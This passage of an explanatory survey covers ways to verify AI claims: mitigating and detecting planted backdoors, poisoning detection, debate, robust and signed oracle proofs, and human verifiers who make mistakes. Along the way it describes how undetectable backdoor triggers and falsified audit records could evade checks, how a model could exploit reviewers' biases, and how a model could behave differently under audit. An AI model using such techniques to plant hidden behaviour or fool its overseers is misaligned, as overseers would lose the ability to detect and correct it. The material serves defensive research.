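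When a complete check is impossible or would take too much work, a user may be able to check random parts instead. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference organiser who tests a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. Like the hidden checks in query delegation, random checks of the schedule catch widespread failures but not rare ones. If only one of 10,000 requirements is violated, 60 random checks will miss it more than 99% of the time. Finding it by random checks takes about as much work as reading the whole schedule. Kilian's argument system avoids this problem by using a special proof format, but the format requires a precise description of the computation.

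Proofs of individual answers do not help with questions that have no determined answer, such as whether a particular patient will be back in hospital within a month. For these, a clinic has to rely on a guarantee about the model as a whole, such as one from PAC verification. Questions about whether an answer is helpful or a contract is fair do have answers, but these are human judgements, so the verifier would have to consult a person.

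## Removing planted flaws without detecting them

Even if a guarantee limits how often a model is wrong, a dishonest company can still choose which inputs it gets wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to screen returns and has human auditors examine only those the model flags. The company could build the model so that it never flags anyone on a secret list. It could also make the model pass any return whose address contains a particular small change, such as "St." for "Street", and sell tax evaders the right change for their return. If the list holds 1,000 of the country's 100 million taxpayers, it affects the model's accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, which a test on a random sample would not pick up.

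Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a planted flaw, or backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a flaw that no efficient test can detect. The proof covers relatively simple models (Quanta Magazine, 2023), but it means that a buyer cannot always identify and reject a flawed model by inspecting it.

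The alternative is mitigation, which neutralises any planted flaw without first determining whether one is present. Zamir compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

### What counts as a clean model

Planted flaws can take too many forms to list, so Goldwasser and colleagues describe them by how the company chose the model. Many functions have a loss of at most ε₀ on a given population, and a dishonest company picks the one that suits it. Mitigation takes that choice away from the company.

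For each population D, the user fixes a distribution G of clean models. G may depend on D but not on the model that the company supplies. It could be, for instance, the range of models that honest training on random records would produce. A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the supplied model f and draw labelled examples from D. It is secure for a family of populations if two conditions hold for every D in the family and every f with a loss of at most ε₀:

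- Security: the mitigator's output is essentially the same as a random draw from G.
- Accuracy: the output has a loss of at most ε₁.

Each condition may fail with a small probability, which shrinks rapidly as the user increases a security parameter s.

Because G is the same for every f, the company has almost no influence on the result. The guarantee applies equally to flaws that arise in training without anyone planting them. The argument is similar to the one for differential privacy, where people need not worry about contributing a record because the published answer would be nearly the same without it. A clean model can still be wrong about a particular taxpayer, but the company cannot choose which one.

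"Essentially the same" can have two meanings. Under total variation security, the distribution of the output is so close to G that no test could tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. For models that predict numbers, a weaker condition called cutoff loss security may be enough. It requires that, for every input, the mitigated prediction is almost certainly within δ of one fixed clean function's prediction.

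A global mitigator outputs a whole clean model. A local mitigator takes one input x* and outputs only the label that a clean model would give it, which can take much less work. A user could satisfy the definition by ignoring the company's model and training a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it uses fewer resources than training a new model.

### Self-correction and its weak point

Goldwasser and colleagues build on program self-correction, a technique that computer scientists developed in the late 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo one million, which means that it keeps only the last six digits. It gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find 700,000 + 500,000, the user picks a random number u, say 450,000, and makes three calls:

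1. 700,000 + u, which gives 150,000.
2. 500,000 − u, which gives 50,000.
3. The sum of those two answers, 150,000 + 50,000, which gives 200,000.

The random number cancels out, so the result is correct if all three answers are. That happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so a single run fails about 39% of the time. This is worse than asking the program directly, but the user can repeat the run with new random numbers and take the majority answer. The majority of 101 runs is wrong about 1% of the time. With 500 runs, or 1,500 calls, the probability of a wrong majority is at most about two in a million. The user never finds out which of the program's answers are wrong.

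An attacker who changes only the answer to 700,000 + 500,000 gains nothing, because a run almost never includes that exact question. A better attack is to make the program's answer one too high on every sum whose first number is 700,000, and leave all other answers correct. Only one question in two million is then wrong, but every run begins with such a sum. All 500 runs give 200,001, so the majority vote returns that wrong answer.

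The weak point is that the first call always contains the user's own number. The mitigators avoid this by querying several related points, each of which, taken alone, looks like a random draw from the population. The probability that a given query gets a wrong answer is then the model's overall error rate, whichever input the attacker has targeted. To corrupt the queries, the company would have to corrupt the model nearly everywhere, and the user would notice the loss of accuracy.

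### A global mitigator for Fourier-heavy functions

A function is τ-heavy if each of its Fourier coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. For example, the rule that a compound is toxic if it contains at least two of three chemical groups is 1/2-heavy, because its nonzero coefficients are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2.

Suppose a company supplies a model of this rule for compounds with 100 possible groups, and has planted a flaw that makes the model wrong on 0.1% of compounds. The user runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the model to list the parities with large coefficients. The model's errors can change a coefficient by at most 0.002, so the four large coefficients stay near 1/2 and all the others stay near zero. The user therefore gets the same four parities whichever compounds the flaw affects.

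The user then estimates the four coefficients from its own tested compounds and discards the company's model. With 254 compounds, all four estimates are within 0.2 of the truth with 95% confidence. Their combined error on any compound is then at most 0.8, which is too small to turn the sum from +1 to −1, so the user recovers the true rule exactly. The mitigator achieves total variation security because the company's model contributes only the list, which would be the same for any accurate model.

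For yes-or-no labels, the theorem covers models that are wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, which is 0.17% for τ = 1/2 and 0.007% for τ = 0.1. The true labels may be noisy, but they must differ from a τ-heavy function on at most the same fraction of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why a method based on this list cannot tolerate much more error in models that output numbers. If two parities each have a coefficient of τ, a company can leave out either one with a squared error of only τ². The list would then reveal which one the company had left out.

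In this example the user did not need the company, because it could have relearned the rule by trying all 161,700 sets of three groups. Mitigation saves computation when the rule depends on more inputs. With 1,000 groups and a rule that depends on ten of them, there are about 10²³ sets to try. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn rules on log₂(n) of n inputs from random examples alone, whereas the mitigator runs in polynomial time. But such rules may have coefficients as small as 2/n. For n = 1,000, the theorem then applies only if the supplied model is wrong on at most about three inputs in 100 million.

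### Local mitigators for linear and polynomial functions

Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts the length of a patient's stay from 100 measurements, and the true length is close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. Someone who wants to manipulate the prediction for one patient, x*, has planted a flaw there. The hospital can work out what the model ought to predict for x* from its predictions elsewhere:

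1. It draws a random point x from the population.
2. It draws a second point x′ on the line that runs from x* through x.
3. It asks the model for predictions at x and x′, and extends the straight line through them back to x*.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

On any line, a linear function is a straight line, so two correct predictions determine the value at x*.

The mitigator favours points x′ that are far from x*. Suppose the inputs fill a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*. Volume grows as the 100th power of distance, so only a fraction 2^(−100) of the ball lies within half a radius of the centre. If the hospital picked x′ evenly along the line, x′ would land in this tiny region half the time, and the company could have corrupted every prediction there without any visible loss of accuracy. The mitigator therefore chooses each distance with probability proportional to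 the volume at that distance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that x′, taken by itself, is then uniformly random, even if x* is not at the centre.

Randomized smoothing fails against planted flaws for the same reason. This defence queries a model at many points close to x* and combines the answers. It works well against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an honestly trained model, because such a model is right at most nearby points. But a dishonest company can make its model wrong at all of these points.

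Querying distant points magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the edge, so x and x′ are usually at almost the same distance from x*. Suppose the distances are 0.997 and 0.987 and the correct predictions are 4.994 and 4.974 days. Extending the line through these values to x* gives 3 days. If the second prediction is 0.001 too high, the line gives 3.1 days, an error a hundred times as large.

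The theorem allows for this conservatively. To ensure an error of at most δ at every input, it requires both the model and some linear function to be within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of measurements. For δ = 0.1 days and n = 100, that is 0.00005 days, or about four seconds, and no hospital's data are that close to linear.

In return, the hospital needs no labelled examples to correct a prediction. About 6,400 queries to the model reduce the probability of failure to 0.02%, however large n is. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled examples. The hospital therefore avoids more labelling as n grows, but the model must also be more accurate.

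The company can still decide where the prediction falls within the margin of δ. If the hospital reserves a bed for anyone predicted to stay at least five days, the company could lower a patient's prediction from 5.05 to 4.95. The hospital can limit this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the prediction and rounding down to a whole day. Shifting the prediction by 0.1 then changes the rounded result with probability at most 10%, but the error can reach 1.1 days.

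If the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric, another version of the mitigator removes the company's influence on the average prediction. The hospital compares the model's predictions with true labels on random patients, estimates the bias the company introduced, and subtracts it. The company can still make the prediction for x* more erratic, but cannot push it consistently up or down. This method needs on the order of √n·ln(n) labelled examples, or about 14,000 for a million measurements, and errors grow by less than a factor of n. However, with the constants in the proof, the bound on the error of any single prediction guarantees nothing until the sample reaches about 2 × 10¹⁷ examples, and 95% confidence requires about 10³¹.

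For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through them. The number of queries again does not depend on n, whereas learning such a polynomial from scratch takes n^Ω(d) examples. A cubic in 100 variables, for example, has 176,851 coefficients. But errors can grow by a factor of 4·(80nd²)^d, which is about 10¹⁵ for this cubic. A model that stored its predictions as ordinary double-precision numbers could barely be accurate enough to allow for that growth.

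Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the mitigated prediction must be close to the true function. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the function that is zero everywhere with the polynomial (1 − r²)^(d/2), where r is the distance from the centre of the ball. For 10,000 variables and d = 4, the polynomial is below 0.0001 on all but about 10^(−22) of the ball, but it equals 1 at the centre. If the company supplies a model that always outputs zero, the model is extremely accurate whichever of the two is the true function, and a mitigator that only queries the model cannot tell whether the prediction at the centre should be 0 or 1.

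### What the user has to know in advance

All three results require a model that is accurate on average and true labels with a known structure. The hospital can check the accuracy itself on random labelled examples. It needs about 300 examples to rule out a failure rate above 1%, as in the test for harmful answers, but about 43,000 to confirm an error rate below 0.007%, which the global mitigator requires for τ = 0.1.

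The structure of the labels is harder to confirm. Goldwasser and colleagues call only this part of the method a security assumption, since the user has no general way to test it. They assume that the company controls the model but not the population, and that the user already knows what the labels look like. If length of stay depends on the product of two measurements, the linear mitigator's guarantee no longer holds. The results also require uniformly distributed inputs, which few real populations have. The distribution must be uniform over all combinations of yes-or-no features for the global mitigator, and over a convex region for the local ones.

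Goldwasser and colleagues show that some restriction on the population is necessary. If a mitigator worked for every population and the company supplied a perfect model, the mitigator would be a learner that can make membership queries. Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries give essentially no speedup to a learner that must work for every population. The learner can draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer the queries itself, since it knows every label in the sample. A rule that is accurate on the sample is also accurate on the real population. The argument does not apply to a mitigator that works only for uniform inputs, because a sample of a million inputs is far from uniform over 2^100 inputs.

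Even with uniform inputs, mitigation is sometimes no better than relearning. Suppose a separate coin toss decides the label of each possible input. Knowing some labels then gives no information about the others, so a mitigator with k labelled examples and q queries does no better than a learner with on the order of k + q labelled examples. A query to a model usually costs much less than a true label, such as the result of a tax audit, but with no pattern to check the model's answers against, the mitigator can only copy them, including any planted flaws.

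Goldwasser and colleagues consider finding broader families of suitable populations a central direction for future work. They also suggest using the model's code or weights, which their mitigators do not use.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can read the model's code might instead try to recognise the trigger, the input that activates a planted flaw, at the moment someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible through a game:

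1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an original function f from a class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from the population.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of the population.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

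The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise, the attacker could make f, rather than f*, the function that behaves unusually on the trigger. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that outputs 1 there and an f* that outputs 1 on some other input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function and an input on which it outputs 0, and could do no better than guess.

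With unlimited computing power, the defender's best achievable confidence is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a constant times dε, where d is the VC dimension. The defender learns a replacement from the suspect function and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. Suppose d is 100 and f* differs from f on one input in 100,000. The defender labels about 20,000 random inputs with the suspect function. This sample has at most a one in five chance of including any altered label. The defender uses it to predict the label of the suspect input, repeats this with many new samples, and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. This strategy wins with probability at least about 98.5%. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and change the label of one, and the defender has no way to detect the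 change.

A defender with limited time can use the same strategy if the class is efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, under two cryptographic assumptions. They assume that one-way functions exist, and that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically. An attacker can then hide the change at x* inside the scrambled code, and an efficient defender does barely better than guessing even when given the code and the trigger.

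Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives a label when it reaches a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.4% of inputs need more than 17 questions. If the trigger needs at most 17 questions in both the original tree and the altered one, the two trees must disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions, which is at least one in 2^34 of all inputs. An attacker who changes the labels of fewer inputs than that must therefore send the trigger to a deeper leaf in one of the trees, probably the altered one. The defender can flag any input that takes more than 17 questions, without learning anything.

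The assumptions in this game differ from those in mitigation in almost every respect.

| | Mitigation | Defendability |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the population and its true labels | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the targeted input | The attacker | Chance |
| Access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
| True labels | May be noisy | Follow a function in the class exactly |
| Labelled examples from the real population | Some mitigators use them | None |
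| The defender's aim | A label that the company cannot influence | To decide whether a label has changed |

Which assumptions are more realistic depends on the flaw. A random trigger is a reasonable model if the company must be able to serve any tax evader who comes to it later. It does not fit a secret list of people the company chose from the start, but mitigation would cover such a list if the labels had the right structure.

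### Detection and mitigation

A local mitigator can also work as a detector. If the clean label for a tax return differs from the supplied model's label, the tax office can flag the return for an auditor. This does not contradict the 2022 result, which concerns testing a model without being given a trigger.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study how far this connection extends. They consider honestly trained models, which have no planted flaws, and an attacker who crafts inputs to fool them. For classification, they find that detection and mitigation are equivalent. For generative models, which may have many correct outputs per input, they describe tasks where a defender can mitigate but, under cryptographic assumptions, cannot detect. Comparing the model's answer with a clean one doesn't reveal an attack in such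 tasks, because two good summaries of the same report, for example, may differ.

Detection may be easier if the defender can examine the training data. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, consider an attacker who tampers with a dataset so that any model trained on it will have a trigger. They argue that any successful attack must leave a statistical trace. Their polynomial-time test finds such attacks with probability better than guessing, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. In experiments on two standard image datasets, it missed about as many attacks as the best existing methods. But the test needs a data source that was clean at some point, and it has to be run on the training data, so a tax office that receives only a finished model couldn't use it.

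## Claims that depend on human judgement

The mitigators in the previous section need true labels that follow a known pattern, such as a weighted sum of measurements. But many labels depend on what a competent person would think, such as whether a contract is well drafted or a chatbot's answer is harmless. Nobody can write down a pattern that these labels follow or a program that computes them.

Chen and colleagues describe a company that trains a language model to write long contracts. To give the model feedback on one contract, somebody has to judge every passage. At two minutes per passage, a lawyer would need 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work, to judge a contract with 10,000 passages. The company wants to prove that the lawyer would approve the contract, and the client wants to check the proof using only a little of the lawyer's time.

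### The lawyer as an oracle

Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source with hidden workings that always gives the same answer to the same question. An oracle-aided computation is an ordinary program that may consult an oracle. For example, the client's program could split the contract into passages, ask the lawyer whether each one is sound, and accept the contract if the lawyer approves at least 9,700 of them. A laboratory test or a web search can also serve as the oracle.

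A proof system relativizes if it still works when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all consult the same arbitrary oracle. Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because its proof turns the computation into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers ("3 and 5" is 15), so the verifier can test the prover's claims at random numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 20 agree on at most 20 points, so if the verifier picks one of a million points at random, a false claim about such a polynomial passes with probability at most 20 in a million.

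This method needs a formula for the whole computation that can also be evaluated on numbers other than zero and one. A lawyer can judge a passage stored as zeros and ones, but not a "passage" whose first digit is 3 and whose second is 5. Fitting a polynomial to the lawyer's judgements of actual passages defines an answer there, but computing the polynomial's value at a random point requires the lawyer's judgement of every possible passage.

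The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whom Chen and colleagues quote, claims that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Its reasoning is that the final authority on whether an AI system has behaved well is usually a person, who can answer questions but cannot be rewritten as a formula. This rule of thumb does not apply where a fixed program can check the answer, as Lean does for formal proofs. Relativizing is also not sufficient, because the oracle represents what people can judge but not the limits on what the AI systems themselves can work out.

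### Why a few questions are not enough

Suppose the client's rule is stricter, and the lawyer must approve every passage. The client may use any protocol that asks the lawyer at most 100 questions and always accepts a good contract from an honest company. If the lawyer would object to one passage, in a random place, the company can run the honest prover's program with that passage marked as approved. The program then sends the same messages it would send for a flawless contract, so the client notices nothing unless it asks the lawyer about the bad passage. The probability of that is at most 1%. To catch the company half the time, the client would have to ask about roughly 5,000 passages.

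This way of cheating takes no more computing power than proving honestly, so a hardness assumption does not help. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove that in the random oracle model (ROM), no argument system lets a verifier check every oracle-aided computation with much less work than the computation takes. Some oracle-aided computations are still easy to check, so researchers have looked for conditions that identify them or change the problem. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, compare three such conditions. The table applies them to a contract of 10,000 passages.

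| Approach | Extra premise | Answers the client needs from the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two equally able provers, one of them honest | 1 |
| Robust computation | Wrong answers to a small share of the questions, say 1%, would not change the result | On the order of 100 |
| Signed answers | A trusted party signs every answer | None, once the company has all 10,000 |

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge. In the contract example, the company's model writes a record of the lawyer's answer on every passage, and a rival model looks for a false entry. If the rival names one, the client asks the lawyer about that passage alone. When some questions depend on earlier answers, the rival names the first entry that is wrong given the ones before it.

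With two competing provers, a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and this result relativizes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed debates in which the honest provers need only polynomial time.

The client relies on the rival to find and report the false entry. Chen and colleagues object that this requires the two models to have the same abilities and the right incentives, and one of them to be truthful. If the rival finds only 90% of fatal clauses, one bad contract in ten gets through, however careful the lawyer is. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that their proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

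Debate may fail even when the opponent is honest and able. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater hides the flaw so well that it is very hard to find, even for an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, addresses this problem but, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), requires the result to be stable, meaning that small variations in the probabilities that go into it do not affect it. If the result is unstable, the protocol returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The sketch also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, describes all current debate protocols as insufficient in at least some way.

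Some experiments suggest that a second prover helps. Zhang and colleagues summarise studies in which human and AI judges heard either one adviser or two opposing ones. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, than with two. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### Robust computation

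Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) do not use a rival prover. They call an oracle-aided computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. They consider this a natural condition for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few different answers would reverse does not mean much.

Suppose the client requires 9,700 approvals and the lawyer would give only 9,500. Changing 1% of the answers raises the count to at most 9,600, so the contract still fails. To make it appear to pass, a company must falsify at least 200 answers. If the program can list all its questions before the lawyer answers any of them, the protocol works as follows.

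1. The company compiles the full record of questions and answers but does not send it. The two parties then exchange messages in an interactive proof of proximity, a type of proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record. It guarantees rejection, with high probability, only if the record is far from every record that would pass. At the end, the client has a list of about 100 positions to read and a test that the entries there must meet.
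2. The company sends those entries. The client applies the test, puts each question to the lawyer, and rejects if any answer differs from the company's.
3. The company proves that these are the questions the program would have asked, so that it cannot replace an awkward passage with an easy one. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol is enough for this, because no lawyer is involved in cutting a contract into passages.
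4. The client accepts if every check succeeds.

A false claim is very likely to fail whatever the company sends in the second step. Since the contract is robustly bad, the true record is far from every record that would pass, so if the company sends true entries, the proof of proximity fails with high probability. If it changes an answer, the lawyer's reply reveals the change. If it changes a question, the third step almost certainly reveals it.

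Ignoring constants, the client needs 1/ε = 100 judgements, which take the lawyer about three hours instead of 333. The client's computer still has to read the whole contract. The messages also get longer as ε grows, because the proof of proximity requires communication roughly proportional to the number of wrong answers it tolerates.

Chen and colleagues also give an argument system that uses hashing and needs only a constant number of messages. The company sends a short hash of the whole record and uses Kilian's method to prove that it holds a record that matches the hash and would pass. The client then picks random positions, the company reveals the entries there, and the client asks the lawyer about them. If at least 1% of the entries are false, 299 checks will find a false one with at least 95% probability and take about ten hours of the lawyer's time.

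The proof needs the robustness premise only for bad contracts. An honest company's record is true, so it passes whether or not the contract is close to the threshold. But if the lawyer would approve 9,650 passages, the company needs to falsify only 50 answers, and 100 random checks would miss all 50 about 61% of the time. So when the premise fails, the client may accept a bad contract, whereas prover-estimator debate returns no answer.

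An honest company must also know what the lawyer would say about all 10,000 passages. Asking the lawyer would take the full two months of the lawyer's work. A capable model might predict the answers instead, but even if it predicted 99.9% of them correctly, 299 checks would turn up at least one mismatch about 26% of the time. The client would therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, as an auditor does when two panels of evaluators disagree.

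### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Legal review often proceeds in stages. Suppose the program first queries the lawyer on whether each of 5,000 passages creates an exception to the limit on damages. It then makes 5,000 further queries, such as whether a certain limit is acceptable given all the exceptions the lawyer has identified.

In the second step of the protocol, the client receives second-stage questions but cannot tell whether they are the right ones. The questions depend on the lawyer's first-stage answers, and the protocol used in the third step cannot handle a computation that includes the lawyer. The company could give another proof of proximity to show that the questions follow from its first-stage record, but this would establish only that they follow from some record close to the true one. One more exception in the record would change the wording of a question, even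 though such a small change may not affect the final verdict.

More than 10¹²⁰ records differ from the true record in at most 1% of the first-stage answers, and each may lead to different second-stage questions. The company could wait until it knew which entries the client wanted to read and then choose the nearby record that suited it best, so a proof of proximity is sound only if the record is fixed before then.

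Chen and colleagues therefore have the company send a checksum of each stage's record before anything else. They choose the checksum so that no two records close to the true one share the same value. If at most one answer could be wrong, the company could add up the position numbers of the "yes" answers. If the true "yes" answers are at positions 2, 3 and 5, the sum is 10. Changing position 4 to "yes" gives 14, and changing position 3 to "no" gives 7. Each possible single change gives a different sum, so sending 14 commits the company to one record. For larger numbers of changes, Chen and colleagues use Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers use to correct errors in stored data.

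The checksum prevents the company from switching records later, though it does not force the company to choose the true record. Each proof of proximity then covers two claims: that the next stage follows from the record, and that the record matches its checksum. The client works backwards from the final verdict through the stages. The last proof is an ordinary one, because the first-stage questions depend only on the contract. If the company commits to a slightly false record, the client relies on the verdict being robust to the difference.

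With d stages and robustness ε, the client needs about d/ε judgements, up to logarithmic factors, so five stages at 1% robustness take about 500. The hashing version needs about 100 regardless of the number of stages, because the hash already fixes the record. With several stages, the robustness premise is also stronger, because a wrong early answer changes the later questions and the verdict must stay the same despite those changes too.

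If the oracle is a database, Chen and colleagues can drop robustness. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, which also assigns values to inputs other than zeros and ones. The company commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the client compares them with the database's extension at a single random point. One query is enough because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. However, the database's operator would have to compute the extension, and a lawyer acting as the oracle could not provide one.

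### One fatal clause

Suppose 9,999 of a contract's 10,000 passages are sound and one makes the client liable without limit for the company's mistakes. A sensible rule rejects this contract, but changing the answer about that passage would reverse the verdict, so the computation is not robust to even 0.01% of wrong answers. A lie about only this clause would almost always escape random checks, like the single violated requirement in the conference schedule.

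Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority. This helps against mistakes that lawyers make at random, but not against a company that chooses which answers to falsify. With five lawyers judging each passage, the record has 50,000 answers, and the company can reverse the verdict on the fatal clause by falsifying three of them, or 0.006% of the record. With one lawyer, it had to falsify 0.01%. Adding lawyers never raises this share above 0.01%, because only one answer in 10,000 concerns the fatal clause.

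Majority votes may not remove even honest mistakes. If each of five lawyers has an independent 10% chance of missing the problem, the majority misses it about 0.9% of the time. If they all had the same training and overlook the same things, the majority still misses it 10% of the time. AISI warns that people's biases correlate strongly across judges and over time.

AISI also expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, if a model misinterprets the task at the start, everything that follows may be worthless. In its agenda, AISI asks whether researchers can find theorems, similar to those on error correction in computing, that turn unstable arguments in ordinary language into stable ones.

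The client could have the lawyer read every clause that might be fatal and leave the rest to the robust protocol. Reading 200 such clauses would take under seven hours. But somebody has to identify those clauses reliably, and a dishonest company could put unlimited liability in the definitions, where nobody would look for it. In a debate, a single fatal clause is easy to expose if the rival is competent, because the rival only has to point to it.

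### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues change the oracle instead of restricting the computation. The lawyer digitally signs each answer together with its question. Anyone with the lawyer's public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce one.

The company collects 10,000 signed answers and sends them to the client, whose computer checks the signatures and computes the verdict without consulting the lawyer. To shorten the message, the company can instead prove that it holds such a record. Kilian's method applies because checking signed answers is an ordinary computation. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, this works for every oracle-aided computation, however unstable. The company with the fatal clause would need a signed approval of that clause, which it cannot forge.

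Signatures save the client's time but not the lawyer's. To obtain 10,000 signed answers, the company needs the lawyer to judge 10,000 passages, and predicting the answers no longer helps. Signatures are therefore of little use for a model in training, because the lawyer's time is the scarce resource. They are more useful when many clients rely on the same contract, or when the oracle is a database or a model running on trusted hardware that signs its outputs.

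The guarantee depends on a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the secret key safe. It also treats the oracle as a fixed function, but a person may answer the same question differently at different times. Suppose a tired lawyer approves a bad clause one time in 20. A company that could submit the clause 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one signed approval. The lawyer would need to keep a log and refuse to answer the same question twice.

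### Keeping the evidence secret

Chiesa and colleagues designed signed oracles mainly to protect privacy. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. In one of their examples, an employer wants to check an AI system's finding that an employee is fit to work at heights. The finding depends on a physician's judgement of medical records that the employer should not see. In another example, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule has passed laboratory tests.

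They prove that, without signatures, some claims of this type have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier does more work than the original computation took. For example, a table could have a row for each of 2¹⁰⁰ possible molecules and a column for each of 100 tests, with every result decided by a coin toss. The company claims that some molecule passes every test. A given molecule does so with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so nobody could find one by searching, and there is about a 37% chance that none exists.

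If no molecule passes every test, a dishonest company can choose any molecule, invent passing results for it, and run the honest prover's program on them. The client then receives the same messages as it would if the molecule really passed. It can detect the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing the molecule's structure. A client that is safe from this deception must therefore learn the structure from an honest company too. The proof rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the client may learn something about the structure but not all of it.

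Adding a rival prover does not avoid the problem. If both provers know the molecule, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only one does, we can treat the rival and the client as a single verifier, and the same argument applies. Robustness does not provide privacy either, because even a single question about whether a molecule binds to a target can reveal the molecule's structure.

The proof uses a table of random results and a claim about all the tests in one row, so it leaves open whether particular claims about medical records or contracts could have private proofs. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove to the client that it holds a molecule and signed results for it without revealing either, though the laboratory still sees the molecule.

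### Human verifiers who make mistakes

The protocols above treat the lawyer's answers as correct by definition. If the lawyer misreads a clause, the company can prove only what follows from the misreading. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the person is instead the verifier and may make mistakes while carrying out the checks, but the claim is true or false regardless of anyone's judgement.

In each round, the person asks the AI system for some detail and checks it. Each successful check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out. The protocol needs an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes each check, whatever the AI system replies. The person can base questions on earlier replies, as long as each round includes a check whose probabilities were fixed before the round,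 such as a check of a randomly chosen requirement. Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence.

Mistakes reduce the protection against false claims, so the person needs more checks, and each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. The table assumes that a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability 1/2 and that, in the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim pass. It also assumes that an honest AI system always gives an adequate reply. The person wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time.

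| Mistakes per check | Checks needed | Minimum chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 98% |
| 5% | 6 | 74% |
| 20% | 9 | 13% |

If the person makes mistakes in 5% of checks, no number of rounds guarantees that this procedure accepts false claims at most 5% of the time and true claims at least 95% of the time. The person would have to make fewer mistakes or use checks that false claims pass less often.

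Smaller checks are one way to reduce mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give a matrix multiplication example in which five small random checks meet both targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. They assume how demanding each task is, and the advantage holds only if the small checks are easy enough to make up for dividing the person's effort among them. However, in an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, where each judge saw only one step of an argument, the judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Similarly, a lawyer who sees only one passage may not notice that it contradicts another.

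The limit on mistakes must also hold for any questions the AI system's replies lead to. As with learned verifiers, a low average error rate is not enough, because a model could learn to exploit the mistakes lawyers tend to make. AISI lists as an open problem whether a debate protocol can prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used language models on both sides, so they do not measure how often human reviewers make mistakes.

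## Which alignment properties these proofs can reach

An AI company might want to prove that its model is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend, in the same way that it would prove a helpfulness rate. The argument would need five premises:

1. Someone can express the property as a score for each answer, or as a claim that a program can decide.
2. The score measures what people care about.
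3. The auditor can sample the situations that matter.
4. The model behaves the same way during the audit as in use.
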